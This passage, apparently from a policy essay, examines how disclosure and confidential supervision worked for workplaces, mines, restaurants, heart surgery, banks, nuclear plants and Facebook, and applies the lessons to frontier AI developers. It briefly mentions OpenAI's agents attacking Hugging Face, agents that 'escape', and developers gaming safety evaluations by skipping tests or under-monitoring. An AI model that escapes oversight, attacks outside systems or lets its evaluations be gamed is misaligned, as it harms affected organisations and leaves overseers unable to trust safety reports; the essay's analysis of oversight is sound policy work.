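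This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they land on. OSHA had told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim just below it. Inspectors could in theory have pushed an employer over it, but in an earlier version of the study, *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) found no unusual bunching of penalties on either side, and the workplaces just above and just below looked alike. OSHA did not apply the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. This makes the comparison less precise but still usable.

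Johnson was mainly interested in the publicised employer's peers, so he counted the violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector. He used inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Inspections that follow a complaint or an accident would have been less reliable, because publicity might change their number.

Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that, after a press release, peers within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations, those within 10 kilometres about 36% fewer, and those within 50 about 30% fewer. Peers also had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, such as a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. This makes the fall in violations more believable, because a death is harder to hide from an inspector than a violation.

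*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2022), a set of slides, estimates that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. It estimates that each peer workplace within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected it, so a release that reaches a few hundred workplaces is worth a couple of hundred inspections. The 2017 version of the study gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but either figure makes a press release far more cost-effective than an inspection.

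The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that employers improved after bad press about a neighbour only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to a union. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and employers improve to avoid a costly dispute. A press release might also have reminded managers that OSHA could inspect and fine them, but if employers had feared only the inspectors, those in areas with weak unions should have improved as well. The effect was also larger in places with strong local newspapers.

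A press release about an AI developer would reach far fewer peers, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, but those companies pay attention to one another. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. This is a rare example in AI of the kind of effect Johnson measured, although the announcement did not come from a regulator.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

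In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. The section required mine owners that report to the SEC to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If inspectors found an imminent danger at a mine, the owner had to announce it within four business days.

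All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had published inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. But it listed them by mine, so putting together an owner's record took some work, and few people visited the site. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore study what happens when public information reaches a larger audience in a more convenient form.

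The study compared mines whose owners had to report to investors with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. At the mines that had to report, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13%, relative to the other mines. Coal miners there also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This suggests that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone is unlikely to have slowed production.

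Christensen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the disaster itself frightened the large, well-known owners more than the others. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends over the previous decade, and they had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that came after other fatal accidents and applied to every mine. Minor citations, which owners did not have to report, also did not increase, as would be expected if inspectors had started to record serious violations as minor ones.

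The reports most plausibly affected the mines through investors. When an owner announced an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with such announcements, and those that advertised socially responsible investment did so the most. Investors reacted more strongly to a citation that the owner announced than to one that appeared only on the government's website. For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 0.41% is $41 million, or 41 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The fall in share price gave managers a reason to improve safety, but the study could not prove that they improved it because of the share price.

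A similar rule for AI developers would be easy to write, but they would have little to report. The government inspects every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, all under the same rules. No public body does this for AI developers. Investors might also care less about a safety finding at a company such as Google, which earns most of its money from other businesses.

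### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results. Two months after the broadcast, an ordinance took effect requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window, though each city in the county could decide whether to adopt it.

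*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5% more on average than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This fall was especially important as evidence that hygiene had improved, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient.

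Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since introduced restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the reported fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates they identified. Fung, Weil and their co-authors also used the Los Angeles grades as a leading example.

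Ho and colleagues planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading system they had designed for Seattle and the surrounding county. They realised the numbers were so erratic that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles data to see why a fall that size had been detectable there. They extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They also collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must by law send to health departments. These reports cover many more cases than hospital records do.

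The longer records show a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators had linked to contaminated eggs. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so they included the decline in illness but missed the outbreak that preceded it. In 1998, the first year of the grades, reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

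Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had, but they still found a benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles. The model's results are therefore not good evidence that grades helped in Los Angeles.

They also found a problem in the model itself. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders. A full version of this comparison calculates

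effect = (F₁ − F₂) − (D₁ − D₂)

where F is the change in foodborne admissions, D is the change in other digestive admissions, 1 is Los Angeles and 2 is the comparison area. The changes are in logarithms, in which −0.19 is a fall of about 17%. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, F was −0.19 in both places, while D was 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is therefore (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, or practically zero. Jin and Leslie's model gives −0.28 on the same data, a fall of about 24%. It assumes that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one fell and the other rose.

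Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had already tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because illness had begun to fall several years before any restaurant displayed a grade.

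The grades could still have prevented quite a lot of illness. In one of the corrected estimates, the effect of compulsory grades was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues also did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems that customers noticed the grades and restaurants tried to earn better ones.

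More recent evidence from San Francisco also suggests that customers respond to hygiene scores they see while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores on the review site Yelp reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second one. But the grades can be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project cites evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time, that grades in San Diego were inflated, and that New York's inspectors scored restaurants inconsistently.

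### Death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and from 1992 it also published rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were so that surgeons who took the hardest cases wouldn't look like the worst.

The adjustment could use only what was in the records, and surgeons usually know more than that after examining a patient. They could therefore improve their figures by turning away patients who were in more danger than the records showed. Even if the adjustment was right on average, cautious surgeons might avoid very ill patients because a few unlucky deaths could ruin their reputation.

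Suppose a surgeon has 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 1% chance of dying after surgery, and 20 very ill patients, each with a 10% chance of dying after surgery and a 20% chance of dying without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is 2.8 and the death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 very ill patients, the death rate after surgery falls to 1%, but the expected number of deaths among the same 100 people rises to 4.8. Adjusting the death rate for patients' illness would correct this only if the records showed how ill the 20 were.

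*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had followed only people who had the operation, so they missed patients who had been turned away. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons do not choose who is in that group.

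After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Their hospital spending in the year before admission, a proxy for illness, fell by about 4 to 5%. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier, so the change came from which patients surgeons operated on. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery rose slightly, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

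Sicker heart attack patients, those who had also been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, repeat heart attacks became more common, and one of the two main estimates showed more deaths. But the death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so someone who looked only at surgical patients would have concluded that the report cards were saving lives.

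Surgeons' accounts fit this explanation. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. They had a reason to protect their ratings, since earlier research had found that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained market share.

The report cards also had some benefits. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them, and the healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that publication had left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. The study covers at most the first four years, and hospitals may have improved their care later.

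### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Publishing safety failings seems to work best when the facts are comparable, when someone who reads them can make a choice that matters to the organisation, and when the organisation cannot easily improve the figures without improving safety. The table applies these conditions to each case.

| Setting | Comparable facts | Audience with a choice | Hard to game |
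|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | Violations of common rules | Workers, where unions are strong | Mostly |
| Mines | Citations under common rules | Investors | Mostly |
| Restaurants | Grades, though inspectors differ | Customers | Partly |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rates | Patients and the doctors who refer them | No |
| Frontier AI | Very few | Some customers, staff and investors | Rarely |

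The evidence that serious harm fell is strongest for workplaces and mines, which met all three conditions. Heart surgery met only the first two, and publication there appears to have hurt the patients most at risk. Four cases are too few to prove that all three conditions are necessary.

Disclosures about frontier AI are hard to compare. In the other four settings, a public authority collected the facts or required organisations to supply them in a standard form. AI developers choose many of their own tests, so public scorecards can show that one developer has a more detailed framework than another, but not that its agents escape half as often.

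AI developers do have customers who can take their business elsewhere, but those customers are often not the people in danger. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a low grade protects himself, whereas a business that stops buying from a careless AI developer is no safer from that developer's agents than before. Hugging Face could not have avoided the July attack by choosing a different supplier. Customers may still leave out of principle or because they worry about their own data, but they have less reason to leave than diners do.

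Employees may be a better audience. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. They can also tell a regulator what they know. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that regulators increasingly use press releases to promote their whistleblower programmes, but describes the effect on whistleblowing as an open question. A press release alone may not persuade staff who fear losing their jobs for talking to outsiders.

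Gaming is the most serious difficulty. The AI equivalent of turning away a sick patient is to skip a test that a model might fail, or to say that a model falls outside the rules, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A company could also look less hard for its own failures. Suppose one developer has ten serious incidents in a year and detects eight, while another has twenty and detects four. A public table of reported incidents would make the second look twice as safe, although it had twice as many incidents. The first would have a reason to spend less on monitoring.

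Developers would find it much harder to game a public list of incidents that outsiders can detect. Hugging Face's security team noticed the July attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it off such a list by failing to look for it. A regulator could publish these incidents in a standard form, with the developer's name and an independent estimate of the damage, much as OSHA publicises its largest penalties. But the list would miss most of what happens inside the companies, including any model that behaves dangerously before it reaches anyone else's computers.

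## Confidential oversight of banks and nuclear plants

Bank supervisors can see almost everything inside a bank but keep most of what they find secret, whereas restaurant grades and OSHA's press releases publicize failings. The American nuclear industry's private inspector works in a similar way to bank supervisors. Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to the examiners who work inside the largest banks, so the examiners' record gives some idea of what METR could achieve.

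### How resident examiners work

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. State regulators also supervise state-chartered banks. A bank can influence which agency supervises it by choosing its charter, but it cannot dismiss its examiners, and the law requires it to give them the information they request.

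A dedicated team of examiners monitors a large bank all year, meeting managers and reading internal risk reports. They also carry out what the Federal Reserve calls horizontal examinations, which cover the same subject at several banks so that examiners can compare them. Examiners then rate the bank. The best-known rating system, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash at short notice) and sensitivity to market risk. Scores run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).

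When examiners find a deficiency, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026) describes the first as a confidential directive to fix a problem or face possible enforcement. If the bank is slow to fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, which may restrict its business. They can also draw up an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding, or take formal enforcement action.

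Ratings and findings stay secret mainly because news of a bank's problems could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The New York Fed tries to move examiners every few years to stop them from growing too close to a bank.

### When the examiners left

Banks nearly always have supervisors, so it is hard to know how they would behave without them. A test came in the 1980s, when the government relocated the office of a regional supervisor of savings and loans, or thrifts, which specialise in mortgage lending. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department chose not to move, and most of the other 11 were low-level administrators. That left two field agents to monitor almost 500 thrifts. If an examination took one agent two weeks, they would have needed nearly ten years to visit every thrift once.

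The thrifts had done nothing to cause this, and they still had to follow the same rules as thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

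In 1986 the government sent in 250 staff from around the country to conduct intensive examinations. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once examiners returned. A 2018 draft found none of these patterns at similar lenders with a different supervisor, which makes it less likely that a wider economic change explains the results.

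This is good evidence that supervision can change conduct without publicity, since thrift examiners, like bank examiners, reported in confidence. But the study compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it doesn't show how much difference adding examiners to an ordinary team would make.

Who examines a bank also matters. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law sets the rotation, so a troubled bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

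*Inconsistent Regulators*, as published in 2014, found that federal examiners lowered bank ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, which undid some of the downgrades. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners, so stricter examination seems to have affected what banks admitted about their own loans.

A stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate, but the researchers linked state leniency to costly outcomes, including more bank failures. They pointed to concern about the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources as reasons for the leniency. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Banning AI assessors from going to work for developers might therefore do less for their independence than the ban's supporters expect.

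### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested its customers' deposits largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a $1.8 billion loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Customers risked losing money if they waited, because insurance did not cover 94% of the bank's deposits, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

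The Fed's examiners already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review of its own supervision reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The oldest dated from June 2019. Seven had been open for more than two years, and fifteen for more than 16 months. Examiners had marked twelve of the 31 as needing immediate attention, one of them since June 2020.

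Six of the findings, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity. One covered the bank's plan for raising money in an emergency. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that when the bank failed, it had only partly corrected the plan.

The examiners had several reasons for not pressing harder:

- They had rated the bank satisfactory in July 2021. When they found the liquidity problems four months later, they questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon.
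- They kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. Examiners in San Francisco usually sought agreement from the Fed's Board staff in Washington before changing a rating, and needed their approval for enforcement against a bank of this size.
- They expected little support. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

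Staff later spent more than seven months preparing another memorandum, this time about the bank's management and controls, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

The p × r × L rule misses this kind of failure because it assumes that a recipient able to act will do so. A fuller version multiplies the expected loss by a, the chance that the recipient acts in time. Suppose examiners are certain to detect a deficiency (p = 1), can act on it themselves (r = 1), and could cost the bank $100 million by doing so (L). If a is only 0.1, the expected loss is $10 million, and a bank that considered only money would not make a $20 million repair. Giving the examiners better access would not change the bank's decision, because they are already certain to detect the deficiency.

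A rival view, argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), is that the examiners were assertive but concentrated on compliance processes and governance rather than on the risks that sank the bank. The open findings partly support this. By my count, 13 of the 31 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners did not issue that one until November 2022, although they had noticed interest-rate weaknesses in earlier examinations. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring examiners to assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators. But the six liquidity findings concerned the weakness that brought the bank down, so better priorities would not have been enough without enforcement.

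The role of deregulation is still disputed. The 2023 review concluded that looser rules and a less assertive supervisory policy had contributed. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. Once reports that this review rejected the 2018 change in the law as a cause and instead found a long-standing culture in which examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a mistake.

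Bowman called the review independent, but the Fed chose the reviewer, Starling, and has not released the full report. Starling says it cannot share the report without its client's permission. Senators had already questioned the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Quarles was the vice chair for supervision until October 2021 and designed the looser rules, and the review later cleared him. The investigator replied to the senators that the work was about "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The Fed would probably not accept a bank's report on itself under these terms. However, both reviews found that examiners knew about serious weaknesses and acted too slowly.

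### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Examiners may hesitate because they have grown too close to the bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why it had missed the danger. It gave him unlimited access on the condition that his report stay secret. ProPublica reports that Beim found examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who weakened findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", meaning that the bank had won over the people supervising it. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused.

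Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with long compliance experience, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and was stationed inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman, thought the bank's code of conduct contained one, and he pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, and a week later he dismissed her, after seven months in the job. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

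Segarra sued, alleging that the New York Fed had retaliated against her for the finding. The New York Fed said it had fired her solely for her performance, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed the lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law Segarra had sued under, and did not rule on the merits.

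The evidence somewhat favours Segarra on the finding. Two experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code would not qualify as the policy the Fed's guidance called for. A Goldman executive also told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Her dismissal is harder to judge, because some colleagues had complained about her manner and the recordings show that she could be blunt.

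The recordings are better evidence about the team's attitude. Silva considered one of Goldman's deals "legal but shady". After a meeting with the bank about the deal, an examiner worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. METR had a similar worry when it wrote about OpenAI's agents, but with more reason, because an AI developer can stop inviting investigators, while Goldman had to answer the Fed's questions.

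Moving examiners every few years disrupts their friendships with a bank's staff, but it doesn't help an examiner whose own managers want a milder finding.

### The nuclear industry's own inspector

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The industry oversees INPO but gave it authority to press individual members to change. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this arrangement unique. The utilities accepted it partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

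INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to evaluate each plant. They judge it against a standard of excellence rather than legal requirements, and INPO gives it a confidential rating. INPO's head presents the ratings at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses would suffer if it had an accident. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to these executives' involvement and to highly critical but private peer review.

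According to a presentation from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, INPO can also follow up a poor rating by taking its concerns as far as the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. The rating also affects the plant's insurance premiums, which is useful because a poor rating then costs the company money without anyone having to decide to punish it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did have to make that decision, and they repeatedly put it off.

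The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine operators and close plants, backs up INPO's oversight. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO may need that support. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. More than two years later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because of misconduct by operators and management.

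The president of the company that ran Peach Bottom resigned in February 1988, after the publication of an unusually critical INPO report. The report called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry", according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). INPO had therefore spotted the decline early, but its private pressure had not fixed it. The president might have lost his job over the shutdown even without the report, so the case does not clearly show that publicity worked where confidentiality had failed.

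American plants have become far more reliable since INPO began. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. Running time is only a rough guide to safety, but a plant that often breaks down cannot run 90% of the time. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

The absence of meltdowns since the accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. The country's roughly 100 reactors have accumulated about 4,500 reactor-years in that time. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 4,500 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none over that period.

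It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. Federal regulation changed after the same accident, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO's Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that utility teams deserve most of the credit, and named INPO alongside research, policy and insurance bodies. The latest official account, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), is not an outside check on either the NRC or INPO because they prepared it together.

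An accident at one AI developer could hurt all of them, as with the utilities. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas many utilities sold electricity in separate regions. Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee METR's full report partly because the contents could help other developers. It would presumably be even less willing to show the report to OpenAI's chief executive.

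### Candour and publicity

The usual argument for confidentiality is that people speak more frankly in private. Beim said his team felt emboldened because their report would stay internal. Bank examiners can demand documents, but they need people to tell them which ones to ask for. Goldman was the first to tell them about the deal Silva disliked. INPO depends even more on candour because it lacks a government agency's legal powers.

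Security is another reason to keep findings confidential. Publishing the liquidity findings on Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 might have started the run earlier, although the bank's losses would have been smaller then. Examiners' files can also be dangerous if they leak. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI assessors could handle the details of a flawed safeguard the same way.

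But confidentiality protects the overseer as well as the bank. Beim gave his report to the New York Fed's president in 2009 and, he said, never heard from him about it again. The public could not read it until 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it. Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed, and outsiders could not question that rating. The Fed published the confidential documents in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* only after the collapse, when it decided that the public interest outweighed secrecy.

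Publicity prompted some response in the Segarra case. ProPublica notes that after it published its story, two senators called for hearings, and Goldman was reportedly changing its policy to stop employees from trading individual stocks and bonds in certain situations.

Outsiders have the same difficulty judging bank supervision today. In 2026 regulators told examiners to issue binding findings only for material financial risks, and to make nonbinding "observations" about everything else. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced the OCC and FDIC's version, which took effect on 2 November. The Fed has also told examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors, if those auditors are good enough, to decide whether the bank has fixed a problem. Regulators say examiners had focused too much on process. Critics answer that weak controls can lead to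 financial losses later.

The Fed's ratings of large banks have improved sharply. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reports that the Fed now considers about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed. The banks may have improved, or the revised system may be easier to pass. The public cannot check which, because the Fed keeps individual ratings secret.

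Supervisors could publish more about their own work without naming any bank. For example, they could report how many findings have been open for more than a year and how often examiners have escalated them. Congress could then ask why some findings have stayed open for years.

Anonymous figures would work less well for AI because readers could often guess which of the few leading developers a figure described. But AI developers also need anonymity less than banks do. Bad news may drive away their customers, but it can't cause a run on deposits that ruins the company overnight. An AI regulator could therefore name the developer when it publishes the age and seriousness of each overdue finding, without waiting twelve months as the PCAOB does with audit firms. Developers might object that publicity would make their staff less frank, which is a good reason to keep interviews confidential but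 doesn't justify hiding whether the company has fixed what the inspectors found.

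## Outside assessments of online platforms and hiring software

Bank examiners work for a public authority, but governments have more often told technology companies to hire their own assessors. This costs the state less but gives the company more control. The United States did this for Facebook's privacy practices, the European Union for very large online platforms, and New York City for software that helps employers choose staff.

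### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to get an independent assessment of it after 180 days, then every two years for 20 years. Facebook could choose the assessor, though an FTC official could reject its choice. Facebook hired PwC, one of the Big Four audit firms.

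The FTC's order required each assessment of Facebook to "certify" that the privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance, so an assessor who found that they weren't could not comply with the order as worded. The FTC automatically received only the first report. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over only if the agency asked.

Facebook (2013) told the FTC that a PwC team of 13 had spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC also inspected documents and tested controls, but it was examining what it called "Management's Assertion", a statement by Facebook's managers that the company had a privacy programme and that its controls worked. Facebook had defined the criteria itself, adapting them from an accounting framework. PwC did not assess whether Facebook complied with privacy laws.

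Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, criticised this kind of assessment in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, a 2018 white paper. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she argues that a company can assert that its programme is reasonable and the assessor can then certify it based on that assertion. Testing the controls only partly solves this. If a company lists 50 controls and the assessor finds that 49 work, the programme looks 98% effective, even though the company may have left the most important control off the list.

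Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, improperly collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016. The estimate of people affected eventually reached 87 million, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. PwC's report for 2015 to 2017 nevertheless found that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", the Daily Herald reported.

Facebook's choice of scope does not fully explain this failure. The data had left Facebook through an outside developer's app, and the company's 2013 letter had listed safeguards for such developers among the main features of its programme. PwC was therefore assessing roughly the right area but either missed the problem or didn't think it serious enough to change the verdict.

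The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC's next assessment, which it never finished, would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the controls were ineffective. Among other faults, Facebook had not properly authorised developers and lacked an adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents. But PwC sent these findings to Facebook in June 2019, more than a year after the scandal broke and the FTC reopened its investigation, when PwC had much more to lose from a clean report than from a critical one.

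### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter terms. The table compares the original order with the new one, which is part of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from independent directors and the FTC |
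| Removing the assessor | No specific rule | Needs a majority vote of those directors |
| Evidence | Generally accepted professional methods | Also bars findings that rely primarily on management's statements |
| Result | Certify that controls are effective | Assess each part and identify gaps |
| Reporting | Later reports to the FTC only on request | Every report to the FTC and the Justice Department |

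The assessor must also explain why its evidence is sufficient. It meets the independent directors every quarter, partly without management present. Facebook must give the assessor all material facts. When Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance, and the FTC (2019) noted that he could be personally liable for a false certification, including under criminal law.

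Facebook still chose and hired its assessor, but the next one was more critical. In 2021 the consulting firm Protiviti said in a 230-page report that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex. Facebook's chief privacy officer for product said the report also confirmed that the order had been a watershed for the company. The new terms probably helped, since they required Protiviti to look for gaps. But Protiviti was a different firm and started work after a famous failure, and there was no comparison group like the one for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

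In 2023 the FTC cited the gaps identified in this report as a reason to tighten the order again (*Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*). It wanted to ban Meta, formerly Facebook, from making money from children's data. Meta called the FTC's reasons baseless and said it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading privacy programme (Insurance Journal, 2023).

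Meta then challenged the FTC's power to reopen the settlement. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government was still asking a court to let the agency proceed. Nearly five years after Protiviti's report, its findings had not led to a stricter order.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their services every year for "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act.

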